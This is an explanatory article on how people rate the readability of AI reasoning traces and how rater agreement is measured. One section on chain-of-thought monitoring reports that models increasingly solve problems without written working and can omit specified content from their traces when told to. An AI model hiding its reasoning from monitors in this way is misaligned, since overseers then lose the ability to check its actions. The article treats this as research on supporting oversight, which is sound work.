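# Human Ratings of the Readability of AI Reasoning Traces, and How Far Raters Agree

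## Reasoning traces and what it means to call one readable

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes after it receives a question and before it gives its final answer. Many papers call it a chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares such a trace with an ordinary chatbot reply. The ordinary reply may show a few steps but follows one approach to the end, while in the trace the model tries several approaches, checks them, drops some and closes with a summary of the best one. Traces often run to thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) and read more like rough notes than a worked solution.

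Researchers have begun asking people to rate how readable reasoning traces are, usually on a short scale. These ratings are useful only if different people give roughly the same score to the same trace, and if the score at least partly reflects what readers understood. Both conditions depend on what "readable" means, and the word has a narrower meaning than people tend to assume.

It also matters whether raters see the raw trace, as the model wrote it, or a rewritten summary, because a rating of a summary measures the summariser's prose. Many commercial products show users a summary instead of the raw trace, and for this reason Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison.

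### Why training gives a model no direct reason to write readably

Developers train reasoning models largely by outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever its trace looks like. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model named R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way without any human-written examples of reasoning. Two rules set its reward. One checked the final answer by matching it against a known solution or by running code against tests. The other checked that the reasoning sat between an opening and a closing marker, without assessing its content.

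For each question the model wrote a group of G outputs, and the rules gave each output a reward r. The training algorithm then worked out how much better or worse each output had done than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive value makes the whole output, including the trace, more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes four outputs in the required format and two of them reach the right answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives values of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A correct output gets +1 whether its trace is in tidy English or switches between English and Chinese, and an incorrect output gets −1 even if its trace is clear.

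Three things indirectly push the trace towards ordinary language, though none of them rewards a human reader's understanding. The model first learned to write from human text. It also has to keep using its own trace as it writes, so the text cannot turn into noise. Finally, the training objective includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek-AI replaced that copy with the latest version from time to time, so the reference point moved as the model changed.

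### DeepSeek's remark about R1-Zero

The history of the topic more or less starts with the DeepSeek-R1 paper, published in January 2025, which reports that R1-Zero suffered from "poor readability, and language mixing". A later passage describes the output as often unsuitable for reading because responses might mix several languages or lack the formatting that highlights an answer for the user. These complaints are rather different, since a reader of both Chinese and English may have no trouble with a mixed trace, and missing formatting is a matter of layout.

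*DeepSeek-R1* makes this remark about R1-Zero's traces without giving a human readability score, a number of readers or a scale. Marjanović and colleagues repeat the complaint in their account of the model's history, also without a measurement. The remark seems to come from developers who had looked at a lot of output and disliked it. It is decent evidence that a problem existed but very little evidence of how large the problem was.

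For the successor model, R1, the company did measure the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, and added a reward equal to it. In a trial on a smaller model, language consistency declined steadily without this reward and held stable with it, though coding results were slightly worse. The paper justifies the reward on the grounds that it fits human preferences and makes the output more readable. That may well be true, but a word count cannot establish it, because a trace can be entirely in English and still make no sense. The human votes in the paper come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose the better of two anonymous models' responses, so they do not isolate the readability of a trace.

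Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it following their examples, and people checked the results. R1's developers then trained it on this material. A rater who finds an R1 trace pleasant to read is therefore partly rating the style the developers chose.

### Why people want to read traces

The most obvious use of a reasoning trace is to check an answer. Someone who gets a long calculation from a model would like to see whether the steps are correct, particularly if redoing the calculation would take all day.

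Safety researchers also want to use reasoning traces to catch harmful plans before an AI system acts on them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this might work because the most serious harms an AI system could do would take sophisticated planning, and long chains of step-by-step reasoning have to pass through the written trace. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things good monitoring can detect.

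In that setting, overseers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Human readability is still relevant, though less directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) treats what a human can follow as a lower bound on what monitors in general can use, since an AI monitor may understand text that people cannot.

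Companies also show reasoning to customers as explanation, partly because customers like it. DeepSeek-AI calls its motive for the conversational rewriting "primarily product-driven" and says that users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. It also concedes that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. A style that users enjoy could therefore raise both readability ratings and users' confidence without any change in the quality of the reasoning.

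It is unclear whether traces will stay usable for oversight, and the latest evidence is not encouraging. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. It also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful. Readability ratings would not reveal that a model can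 solve problems without written working or leave content out of its trace, because raters can only score the text that is there.

### Four questions about one trace

Imagine that someone asks a model the following. A car drives 60 km to a town at 60 km/h and drives back along the same road at 30 km/h. What is its average speed for the round trip? The model writes this trace:

> The trip out is at 60 km/h and the trip back is at 30. Both legs are the same length, so neither speed counts for more than the other. The average of 60 and 30 is 45. I can check this: 45 is halfway between them, which fits. So the answer is 45 km/h.

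Readability is how easily a person can follow the text of a reasoning trace. Many papers call this legibility. Emmons and colleagues, whose five-level legibility scale is covered in a later section, count a trace as legible if a person can follow it, even when the reasoning is confused or follows a wrong path. Other researchers use the term differently. Roytburg and colleagues criticize earlier work for defining legibility inconsistently, and they measure it by whether a weaker model can reach the right answer when shown part of the trace. A paper can therefore report a legibility score that involved no human reader.

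The reasoning is incorrect. The outward leg takes one hour and the return takes two, so the car covers 120 km in three hours and averages 40 km/h. The mistake is the claim that neither speed counts for more. The car spends twice as long at the lower speed, so that speed should get twice the weight in the average. Correctness here means that the steps are true and support the conclusion. This is stricter than requiring a right final answer, because two mistakes can cancel out.

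*Could I find an error in it?* That depends on the reader. A physics teacher will probably notice the error in the second sentence. Someone who has always averaged speeds this way may accept it and be reassured by the line that begins with "Check", although that line tests nothing. The sentence containing the error is short and clear, but that doesn't make the error easy to notice. To find out whether readers can catch it, researchers have to ask them to look for it and count how many succeed.

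*Do I know what drove the model's answer?* Suppose the person had added "I think it's 45" to the question, and the trace never mentioned it. The model might have answered 45 anyway, or the suggestion might have influenced it, and reading the trace can't settle which. A researcher could ask the question many times with the suggestion and many times without it. If the model mostly answers 45 with the suggestion and 40 without it, the suggestion influenced the answer and the trace left that out. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer, and these repeated runs test the influence of only one input. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can currently measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Levy and colleagues test readers on a narrower question by asking them which earlier step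 of a trace a later step depended on.

The word "faithful" can mislead because it has an everyday sense, agreement between two texts, that raters can judge. When DeepSeek-AI had a model turn raw reasoning into a clean solution, it instructed the model to stay faithful to the given thought process, meaning that it should add no new steps. Some questionnaires use the word in a similar way, and a high "faithfulness" score from their raters gives no information about what happened inside the model.

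A trace can also be correct and easy to check but hard to read. One for the same problem might read "60/60 1, 60/30 两 2, tot 3, 120 durch 3 ok 40". Most people would rate its readability poorly, but a patient reader could check it in seconds because all the numbers are there. A trace that said only "This one is easy, it's 40 km/h" would be pleasant to read, but it would contain no reasoning to check. Emmons and colleagues measure that defect separately as coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

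### The parts of a rating protocol

A rating protocol is the full procedure for collecting judgments. It has six parts, and a score means little without all of them. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Part | What the researchers decide | A possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Which models and problems supply the traces, how long the traces are, and whether raters see them raw | 40 raw traces on school mathematics, each under 300 words |
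| Raters | Who reads, how many people read each trace, and what they know about the subject and the language | Three mathematics teachers per trace |
| Instructions | What raters hear about the task, and what they should ignore | "Judge how easy the text is to follow, even if you think it is wrong" |
| Questions | The exact wording put to the raters | "How easily could you follow this text?" |
| Scale | The range of scores and what each score stands for | 1 (could not follow it) to 5 (followed it without effort) |
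| Way of combining scores | How several raters' scores become one result | The mean of the three scores |

Small changes in these choices can change which of the four questions raters answer. If the instruction in the table were missing, a teacher who spotted the mistake about average speed might mark the trace down, and the score would then mix readability with correctness. Asking "Is this explanation clear?" can cause the same problem, since many people will not call an explanation clear if they think it is wrong. The raters' background matters just as much. Raters who read Chinese, English and German would have little trouble with the multilingual trace above, while raters who read only English might honestly call it gibberish.

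The last row of the table can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose three raters give a trace 5, 5 and 2. The mean is 4 and the median is 5, and either number alone suggests that the raters approved of the trace. The third rater may have been careless, or may have been the only one who tried to follow every step. To tell a stray score from a real difference between readers, researchers need the individual scores, a good number of traces, and a way to estimate how much agreement chance alone would produce.

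## How agreement between raters is calculated and what it shows

If two people read the same 100 traces, mark each "readable" or "not readable", and give the same verdict on 95, their percent agreement, also called observed agreement, is 95%. This is the simplest measure of agreement.

Raters can agree quite often without reading the traces. Two raters who chose between two labels by tossing coins would match on about half of the traces. If they picked scores at random from a five-point scale, they would match on only about a fifth, so 60% agreement is 10 percentage points above chance in the first case and 40 points above it in the second. Chance agreement is even higher when one label is much more common than the others. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who assign labels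 at random in those proportions will both choose the common label on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of items and both choose the rare one on 0.25%. Their expected agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly below chance.

### Cohen's kappa

The best-known correction for luck is kappa, which Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced for two raters and unordered categories:

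$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their overall habits, such as calling half the traces "readable", but ignored which trace they were rating. The denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance, and the numerator is how much the raters actually reached. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

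Suppose the 100 traces were split roughly evenly between readable and unreadable. Both raters called 50 of them readable and 45 unreadable, so they agreed on 95%. Rater A alone called 3 readable, and rater B alone called 2 readable. A therefore said "readable" 53 times and B 52 times. By chance, they would both say "readable" on 0.53 × 0.52 = 27.6% of traces and both say "not readable" on 0.47 × 0.48 = 22.6%, so $P_e$ is about 0.501. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.90.

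According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), chance agreement is estimated from a model of how raters would behave without the agreement of interest, rather than observed directly, so a different model gives a different coefficient. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own proportions, while Scott's pi, an older coefficient, pools the two raters' proportions. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that Cohen's choice can raise kappa when raters have different habits, even though that difference is itself a sign of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio also prefer pooled proportions for judging a rating procedure, but they find that the two coefficients rarely differ much and get closer as raters are added.

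The names are also confusing, because Fleiss's kappa, the usual version for three or more raters, is an extension of Scott's pi. Readers need to know which version a paper used, so reporting only "kappa" is not enough.

### Ordered scales, larger panels and missing scores

Plain kappa counts every mismatch as equally bad. That is wrong for a five-point readability scale, where a 4 against a 5 is a minor disagreement and a 1 against a 5 is a serious one. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced partial credit for near misses. A gap of four points counts four times as much as a gap of one with linear weights and sixteen times as much with quadratic weights, so authors need to state which they used.

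Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between different people's scores for the same trace. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole collection, whichever traces they belong to. Alpha is 0 when scores for the same trace differ, on average, as much as scores picked from anywhere in the data. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives separate rules for unordered categories, ranks, and evenly spaced numbers. Any mismatch between unordered categories counts as 1, and the distance between evenly spaced numbers is their squared difference.

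Alpha is convenient for rating studies because it works with any number of raters and with missing scores. If one of four raters skips a trace, the other three scores still form pairs. A trace with only one score is excluded because there is no other score to compare it with.

Hayes and Krippendorff give an example with ordered ratings and missing judgments. Five observers read up to 40 newspaper articles about a political race and rated how each one portrayed the challenger, on a four-step scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". They supplied 159 of the 200 possible judgments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 when the steps were treated as ranks but 0.48 when they were treated as unordered categories, because most disagreements were one step apart. Two studies of trace readability could easily differ by that much just because one treated its ratings as ranks and the other as unordered categories.

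The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as numbers and asks how much of their variance comes from real differences between the texts. If everyone on a panel rates every trace, the variance has three parts: differences between traces ($\sigma^2_T$), differences in how strict the raters are ($\sigma^2_R$), and everything left over ($\sigma^2_E$). Two versions follow:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E}$$

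The consistency version of the intraclass correlation ignores how strict raters are, so a harsh rater and a lenient one count as perfectly reliable if their scores always differ by the same amount. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six common variants, following Shrout and Fleiss's 1979 framework. The choice depends on whether the same people rated every text, whether they represent a larger population of raters, and whether the study will use one person's score or an average.

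| Measure | Scores it suits | Raters | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two, or pairs from a larger panel | Luck alone can make it high |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two | Unstable when nearly all scores are the same |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scales | Two | The value depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers | Two or more, with gaps allowed | The value depends on the distance rule |
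| Intraclass correlation | Scores treated as numbers | Two or more | Versions for one rater and for an average differ widely |

### The ceiling problem

All of these corrections run into difficulty when nearly every text gets the same score. This matters for reasoning traces because some studies report legibility scores close to the top of the scale, as the next section describes. Compare the mixed set of traces above with a set from a model that nearly always writes readably:

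| | Mixed traces | Mostly readable traces |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "readable" | 50 | 94 |
| Both say "not readable" | 45 | 1 |
| Only A says "readable" | 3 | 3 |
| Only B says "readable" | 2 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 50.1% | 93.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The raters disagree on five traces in each column. In the second column, though, A rates 97 traces "readable" and B rates 96, so they would be expected to agree on 93.2% of traces by chance. They could exceed chance by at most 6.8 percentage points, and they exceeded it by only 1.8.

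In the second column, A marked three traces as unreadable and B marked four, but they had only one in common. That is poor agreement for anyone relying on these raters to find unreadable traces. Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is rare, kappa is close to the rate at which one rater's rare labels match the other's, which here is between a quarter and a third. In the mixed set, the raters marked 47 and 48 traces as unreadable and had 45 in common.

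The low value is informative, but it rests on very little evidence. Kappa would have been −0.02 if both raters had accepted the one trace they both rejected, and 0.42 if they had both rejected one more of the traces they both accepted. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of court decisions, reports the same instability for Likert ratings that clustered on one score. Its counts, which were well spread out, gave a weighted kappa of 0.91.

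If one rater gives every text the same verdict, observed agreement equals expected agreement, so kappa is exactly 0 no matter how often the other rater agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0 from checks in which one annotator chose the dominant category every time.

### Three remedies and their critics

Many statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox and regard it as a defect in the formula. Kilem Gwet, who covers the subject in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, proposed a replacement called AC1. It keeps the shape of kappa but changes the estimate of luck. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) writes it out as

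$$P_e^* = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $k$ is the number of categories and $p_j$ is the share of all ratings that fall in category $j$. In the mostly readable set, 96.5% of ratings are "readable", so the estimate is 2 × 0.965 × 0.035, or about 0.07, where kappa had 0.93. AC1 is then 0.95. For the mixed set it is 0.90, the same as kappa.

According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet argues that kappa computes chance agreement from all the ratings, as though raters had assigned every one of them at random. This assumption is odd because raters mostly read the text and decide on a rating. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very alike, so a low kappa would reflect the similarity of the texts. There are also practical arguments for AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement*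 cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one outcome accounts for more than 60% of cases.

Vach and Gerke, whose objection *Multi-Label Agreement* also reports, stress that AC1 rests on a different model from kappa, so it isn't a corrected estimate of the same quantity. Suppose the raters in the example instead both accept 95 traces, never both reject one, and split on the other five as before. They now disagree about every trace that either of them called unreadable, yet AC1 is still 0.95. Two people who answered at random, each saying "readable" 97% of the time, would score about 0.94. When nearly all traces are rated readable, a high AC1 therefore adds very little to the percent agreement, and it can't establish that the raters can tell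 a readable trace from an unreadable one.

AC1 also needs its own labels for levels of agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which used diagnoses of personality disorders, one pair of raters scored 0.565 on kappa and 0.757 on AC1. A common table of labels would call the first "moderate" and the second "substantial", though the ratings were the same. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying those labels to AC1 for this reason.

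An easier remedy is to report raw agreement next to the corrected figure. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends this after finding average raw agreement of 95%, an AC1 of 0.945 and a kappa that suggested only moderate agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* also gives all three numbers. This is good practice, but it doesn't settle which figure to trust, and authors tend to choose the one that favors them. Both of these papers, and *From Judgments to Issues*, treat the higher figures as the better measure of their raters' agreement. A full cross-tabulation of the raters' labels would be more useful to readers, and for two raters and two categories it takes only four numbers.

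The remaining option is to choose more varied texts. This deals with the cause, since raters can't show that they can tell good traces from bad ones unless they see enough of both. But Hayes and Krippendorff want the sample to be random, or close to it, so that the result applies to the texts in question. A kappa of 0.90 on a set where half the traces are unreadable doesn't show how well raters would agree on a model whose traces are nearly all readable.

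Random sampling requires many traces when one label is rare, though. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that each category should appear often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If 3.5% of ratings are "not readable", two raters will agree on that label by chance about once in 800 traces, so the sample would need more than 4,000. For most studies, it is more realistic to use a random sample to estimate how many traces are readable and a separate, deliberately varied sample to test rater agreement.

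### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha shares a name with Krippendorff's alpha but measures something else. Lee Cronbach published it in 1951 as a measure of internal consistency, meaning how closely a set of scores hang together. Researchers often use it for questionnaires with several questions, and some use it for panels with several raters. For $k$ raters,

$$\alpha_C = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

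where $s_i^2$ is the variance of rater $i$'s scores and $s_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the totals across raters. The value is high when the raters' scores rise and fall together.

Suppose rater A scores three traces 1, 2 and 3, and rater B scores them 3, 4 and 5. Each rater's scores have a variance of 1. The totals are 4, 6 and 8, with a variance of 4. Cronbach's alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1, the highest possible value, although the raters never gave a trace the same score and A could not follow a trace that B put in the middle of the scale. Krippendorff's alpha for evenly spaced numbers is 0, because the squared difference within each trace is 4 and the average squared difference between any two of the six scores is also 4. The consistency version of the ICC is 1 and the agreement version is 0.33.

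Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cronbach's alpha as a measure of agreement but accept it as a measure of how reliable an average across raters is. When researchers compute it across questions, it is even less suitable as a measure of agreement between raters. A rater who finds a trace "clear" will probably also call it "easy to follow" and "well organized", and these similar answers produce a high value even if the next rater thinks the trace is gibberish. The R2IF study, covered in the section on questionnaires, reports this coefficient.

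### Averaging over more raters

If individual raters are unreliable, researchers can average several of them. Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula in 1910 for how much this helps. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

A reliability of 0.3 means that 30% of the variance in one person's scores comes from real differences between traces and 70% is noise. Averaging three raters' scores leaves the 30% unchanged and divides the noise by three, to about 23%. The reliability of the average is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.23), or about 0.56. With ten raters, the noise falls to 7% and the reliability rises to about 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 raters.

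The formula assumes that raters are about equally good and that their errors are independent. If everyone on the panel skims the last third of a long trace, adding more raters won't remove that shared error from the average. Averaging also doesn't make individual raters agree more. If the average of ten raters' scores has a reliability of 0.81, any one rater's score still has a reliability of 0.3, and a paper could truthfully report either figure.

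Cronbach's alpha follows the same arithmetic. If ten raters' scores are equally variable and correlate with each other at 0.3 on average, alpha is 0.81. The same holds for ten questions answered by one group of people. A high alpha may come mostly from the number of raters or questions, so readers need that number to interpret it.

### The dispute over cut-offs

Conventions differ on what value is good enough. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed calling kappa values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis set a stricter scale. It accepts data above 0.8, allows tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, and discards anything lower, including a result of 0.65 that Landis and Koch would call "substantial".

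Neither set of numbers is based on how much error a particular study can tolerate. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art" and note that Krippendorff first proposed the 0.67 boundary very tentatively. He later called even 0.8 a low standard. James reports that medical and psychological researchers often want an ICC above 0.75. James also cites Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and propose comparing a study's agreement with the agreement in a replication.

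A single alpha value also doesn't show sampling error. In the newspaper example, the alpha of 0.76 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.8 but only about a 1% chance that it was below 0.7, so the data would fail a threshold of 0.8 and comfortably pass one of 0.7. It makes more sense to base the required level of agreement on how the ratings will be used. Individual scores with a good deal of noise can still be used to compare two models' average readability over hundreds of traces, but not to decide whether an overseer can follow one particular trace.

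### Disagreement as error or as information

Behind the argument over cut-offs is a more basic one about whether raters ought to agree. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, questioned the common view that a human evaluation is more valuable the higher its agreement. A year later, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, examined 135 papers with human evaluations of computer-generated text. Only 24 reported agreement at all, and average kappa and alpha values fell below 0.67. By the strict convention, the field should have thrown most of those evaluations away. (It would also have to throw away the ratings of short model explanations that Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, collected, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04.)

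Amidei and colleagues argue that people differ in background knowledge, education and ideas about language, so it is unreasonable to expect identical scores for something like fluency or comprehensibility. They suggest also looking at correlation, which shows whether one rater's scores rise and fall with another's. In their best example, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52, which is too low by the strict convention, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically gave higher scores than the first, and the third gave higher scores than the second.

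The point about strictness is fair, but 0.98 makes agreement look stronger than it is. The coefficient, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, leaves out pairs of items that either rater scored as equal, and a four-point scale produces many such ties. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to run higher than other correlations. Correlation is enough to support the claim that model A's traces are more readable than model B's, provided the same people rated both, but not the claim that people can follow model A's traces, because a strict rater and a lenient one may order the traces identically and still disagree about whether any of them is readable.

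Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, questions whether there is always a single right label to agree on. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences that are plausible because an item is ambiguous, the judgment is subjective or several answers are acceptable. The term excludes annotation errors, such as slips of attention. Majority votes and averages hide whether a disagreement is variation or error, so Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels, with information about the annotators where they can do so responsibly.

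This view suits readability well. A 5 and a 1 for the multilingual trace in the previous section may both be accurate reports, in which case their average of 3 matches neither rater's experience. But the view could also be used to excuse any amount of careless rating, and Plank accepts that separating errors from real variation remains an open challenge. Researchers can check raters' consistency by giving them some of the same traces again after a delay. A rater who scores a trace 2 both times while others give it 5 probably has a stable view of it, whereas one who gives it 2 and then 5 is adding noise. Researchers can also test whether disagreement is related to what they know about the raters, such as their language or subject knowledge.

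### Agreement without validity

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the scores measure readability. Artstein and Poesio give the example of witnesses who may share a prejudice and all be wrong about what happened. Similarly, if the instructions told raters to give 5 to any trace with numbered steps and 1 to any other, agreement would be close to perfect, but the scores would only show whether a trace had numbered steps.

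Study conditions can also inflate agreement by accident. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Raters who glance at the layout of a 5,000-word trace could well agree more than raters who read it, because layout is easier to see than difficulties in the text. Long-standing colleagues may agree because they know what the study is for, which is why Artstein and Poesio consider using them as raters a threat to reproducibility.

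Low reliability limits validity. Under the same assumptions as the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation between a rating and anything else can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. With a reliability of 0.3, one person's readability scores could correlate at most at about 0.55 with readers' true understanding, even if readability and understanding were the same thing. For the average of ten such raters, the limit is about 0.90. A weak correlation between ratings and comprehension may therefore mean that the ratings measure something other than comprehension, or only that there were too few raters. Showing a strong correlation requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as a test of what readers took from the trace.

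## Scales, rubrics and the text that raters are shown

Researchers who ask people to judge computer-generated text have never agreed on names for the qualities they measure. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) counted more than 200 terms for aspects of quality across 165 papers with human evaluations. Work on reasoning traces is newer but has the same problem. Roytburg and colleagues point out that Jose grades "legibility" by looking for meaningless text, while Kirchner and colleagues use the word for how well a weak model can reject a stronger model's bad answers. Bhambri and colleagues ask people to judge the traces, using a questionnaire covered in the next section.

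Two studies that share a definition can still get different kinds of numbers, because there are several ways to ask.

| Form of the question | What the rater does | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Likert item | Picks a point on a short scale, such as 1 to 5 | One person's impression, by that person's own standard |
| Rubric | Matches the trace to one of several written descriptions | The description that fitted best |
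| Choice between two traces | Picks the one that is easier to follow, or calls a tie | How often one kind of trace beat another |
| Ranking | Puts several traces in order | A trace's place among the ones shown |

### Private standards and halo effects

A Likert item is quick to write and answer, but each rater has to decide what its points mean. One rater keeps 5 for textbook prose, and another gives 5 to any trace they managed to finish, so their scores of 3 and 5 could describe the same experience of the same trace. A rubric replaces these private standards with a shared one if every trace fits one of its descriptions reasonably well.

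Both forms are open to halo effects, in which a rater's opinion of one quality influences the scores for others. A teacher might, for example, give a clear trace a low readability score because it contains a mistake. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes how the organizers of the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition for systems that turn structured data into sentences, tried to prevent this. They collected ratings of "quality" and "naturalness" separately, and hid the source data from the people rating naturalness so that factual errors could not affect the score. Similarly, a study of reasoning traces could hide the correct answer and ask about readability before anything else. It should still show the question, because raters need to know the problem to follow the solution.

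### Choosing between traces

Raters who choose between two traces don't need a general standard for "readable", which removes one large source of disagreement. A direct comparison can also pick up differences too small to change a score. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports an example from language models that judge recorded speech. One judge gave identical scores to about 85% of recordings with and without added silence, but chose the version with silence only about 7% of the time when it compared the two directly. Human readers of text may behave differently, but comparisons are an obvious thing to try when nearly every trace scores at the top of the scale (the ceiling problem of the previous section).

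The order of items affects comparisons because some judges favor whichever item comes first or second. The usual fix is to present each pair in both orders and average the results, as *Louder, Longer, Livelier* does.

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the best example for reasoning traces. The researchers trained models to divide their output into labeled parts, including a restatement of the problem, a list of facts and a plan. They compared the traces with those of "Plain" models, which had the same amount of training but no such labels. Judges used a five-point scale, from one trace being clearly easier to read, through "equally readable", to the other being clearly easier. The human judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers compared the traces for each problem, and there were 20 problems from each of four benchmarks. Claude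 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, judged the same pair of models.

| Judge | ReFIne clearly better | ReFIne slightly better | Equal | Plain slightly better | Plain clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 26.4% | 26.0% | 0.9% | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus | 2.8% | 23.5% | 52.0% | 19.4% | 2.3% |

The workers preferred ReFIne by 52.4% to 46.7%. With 240 judgments, the margin of error on a share near one half is at least 6 percentage points, so this lead could easily be luck. On the MATH-500 benchmark, they preferred Plain by 56.0% to 42.3%. The stronger evidence for ReFIne is that workers rated it "clearly better" more than twice as often as Plain, though each worker again decided what counts as "clearly". Sun and colleagues conclude that people and model judges agree on the direction of the effect. The totals do agree in direction, but the human evidence is weak.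 A third judge, the model QwQ-32B, favored ReFIne by a wide margin, so using only that judge would have made the difference look much larger than it did to people.

A win rate is hard to interpret without the number of ties. People and Claude Opus worked from the same instructions, but people almost never called a tie, while Claude Opus did so about half the time. When ties are excluded, ReFIne wins nearly the same share of comparisons with both, 53% for people and 55% for Claude Opus.

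Correctness can influence a choice between two traces as easily as it can a score. Sun and colleagues told their model judge to ignore whether the mathematics was right. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) takes a stricter approach and has its model judge compare only pairs in which both traces reached the correct answer. That judge assesses qualities such as the soundness of individual steps, not readability, but the same rule would work in a readability study.

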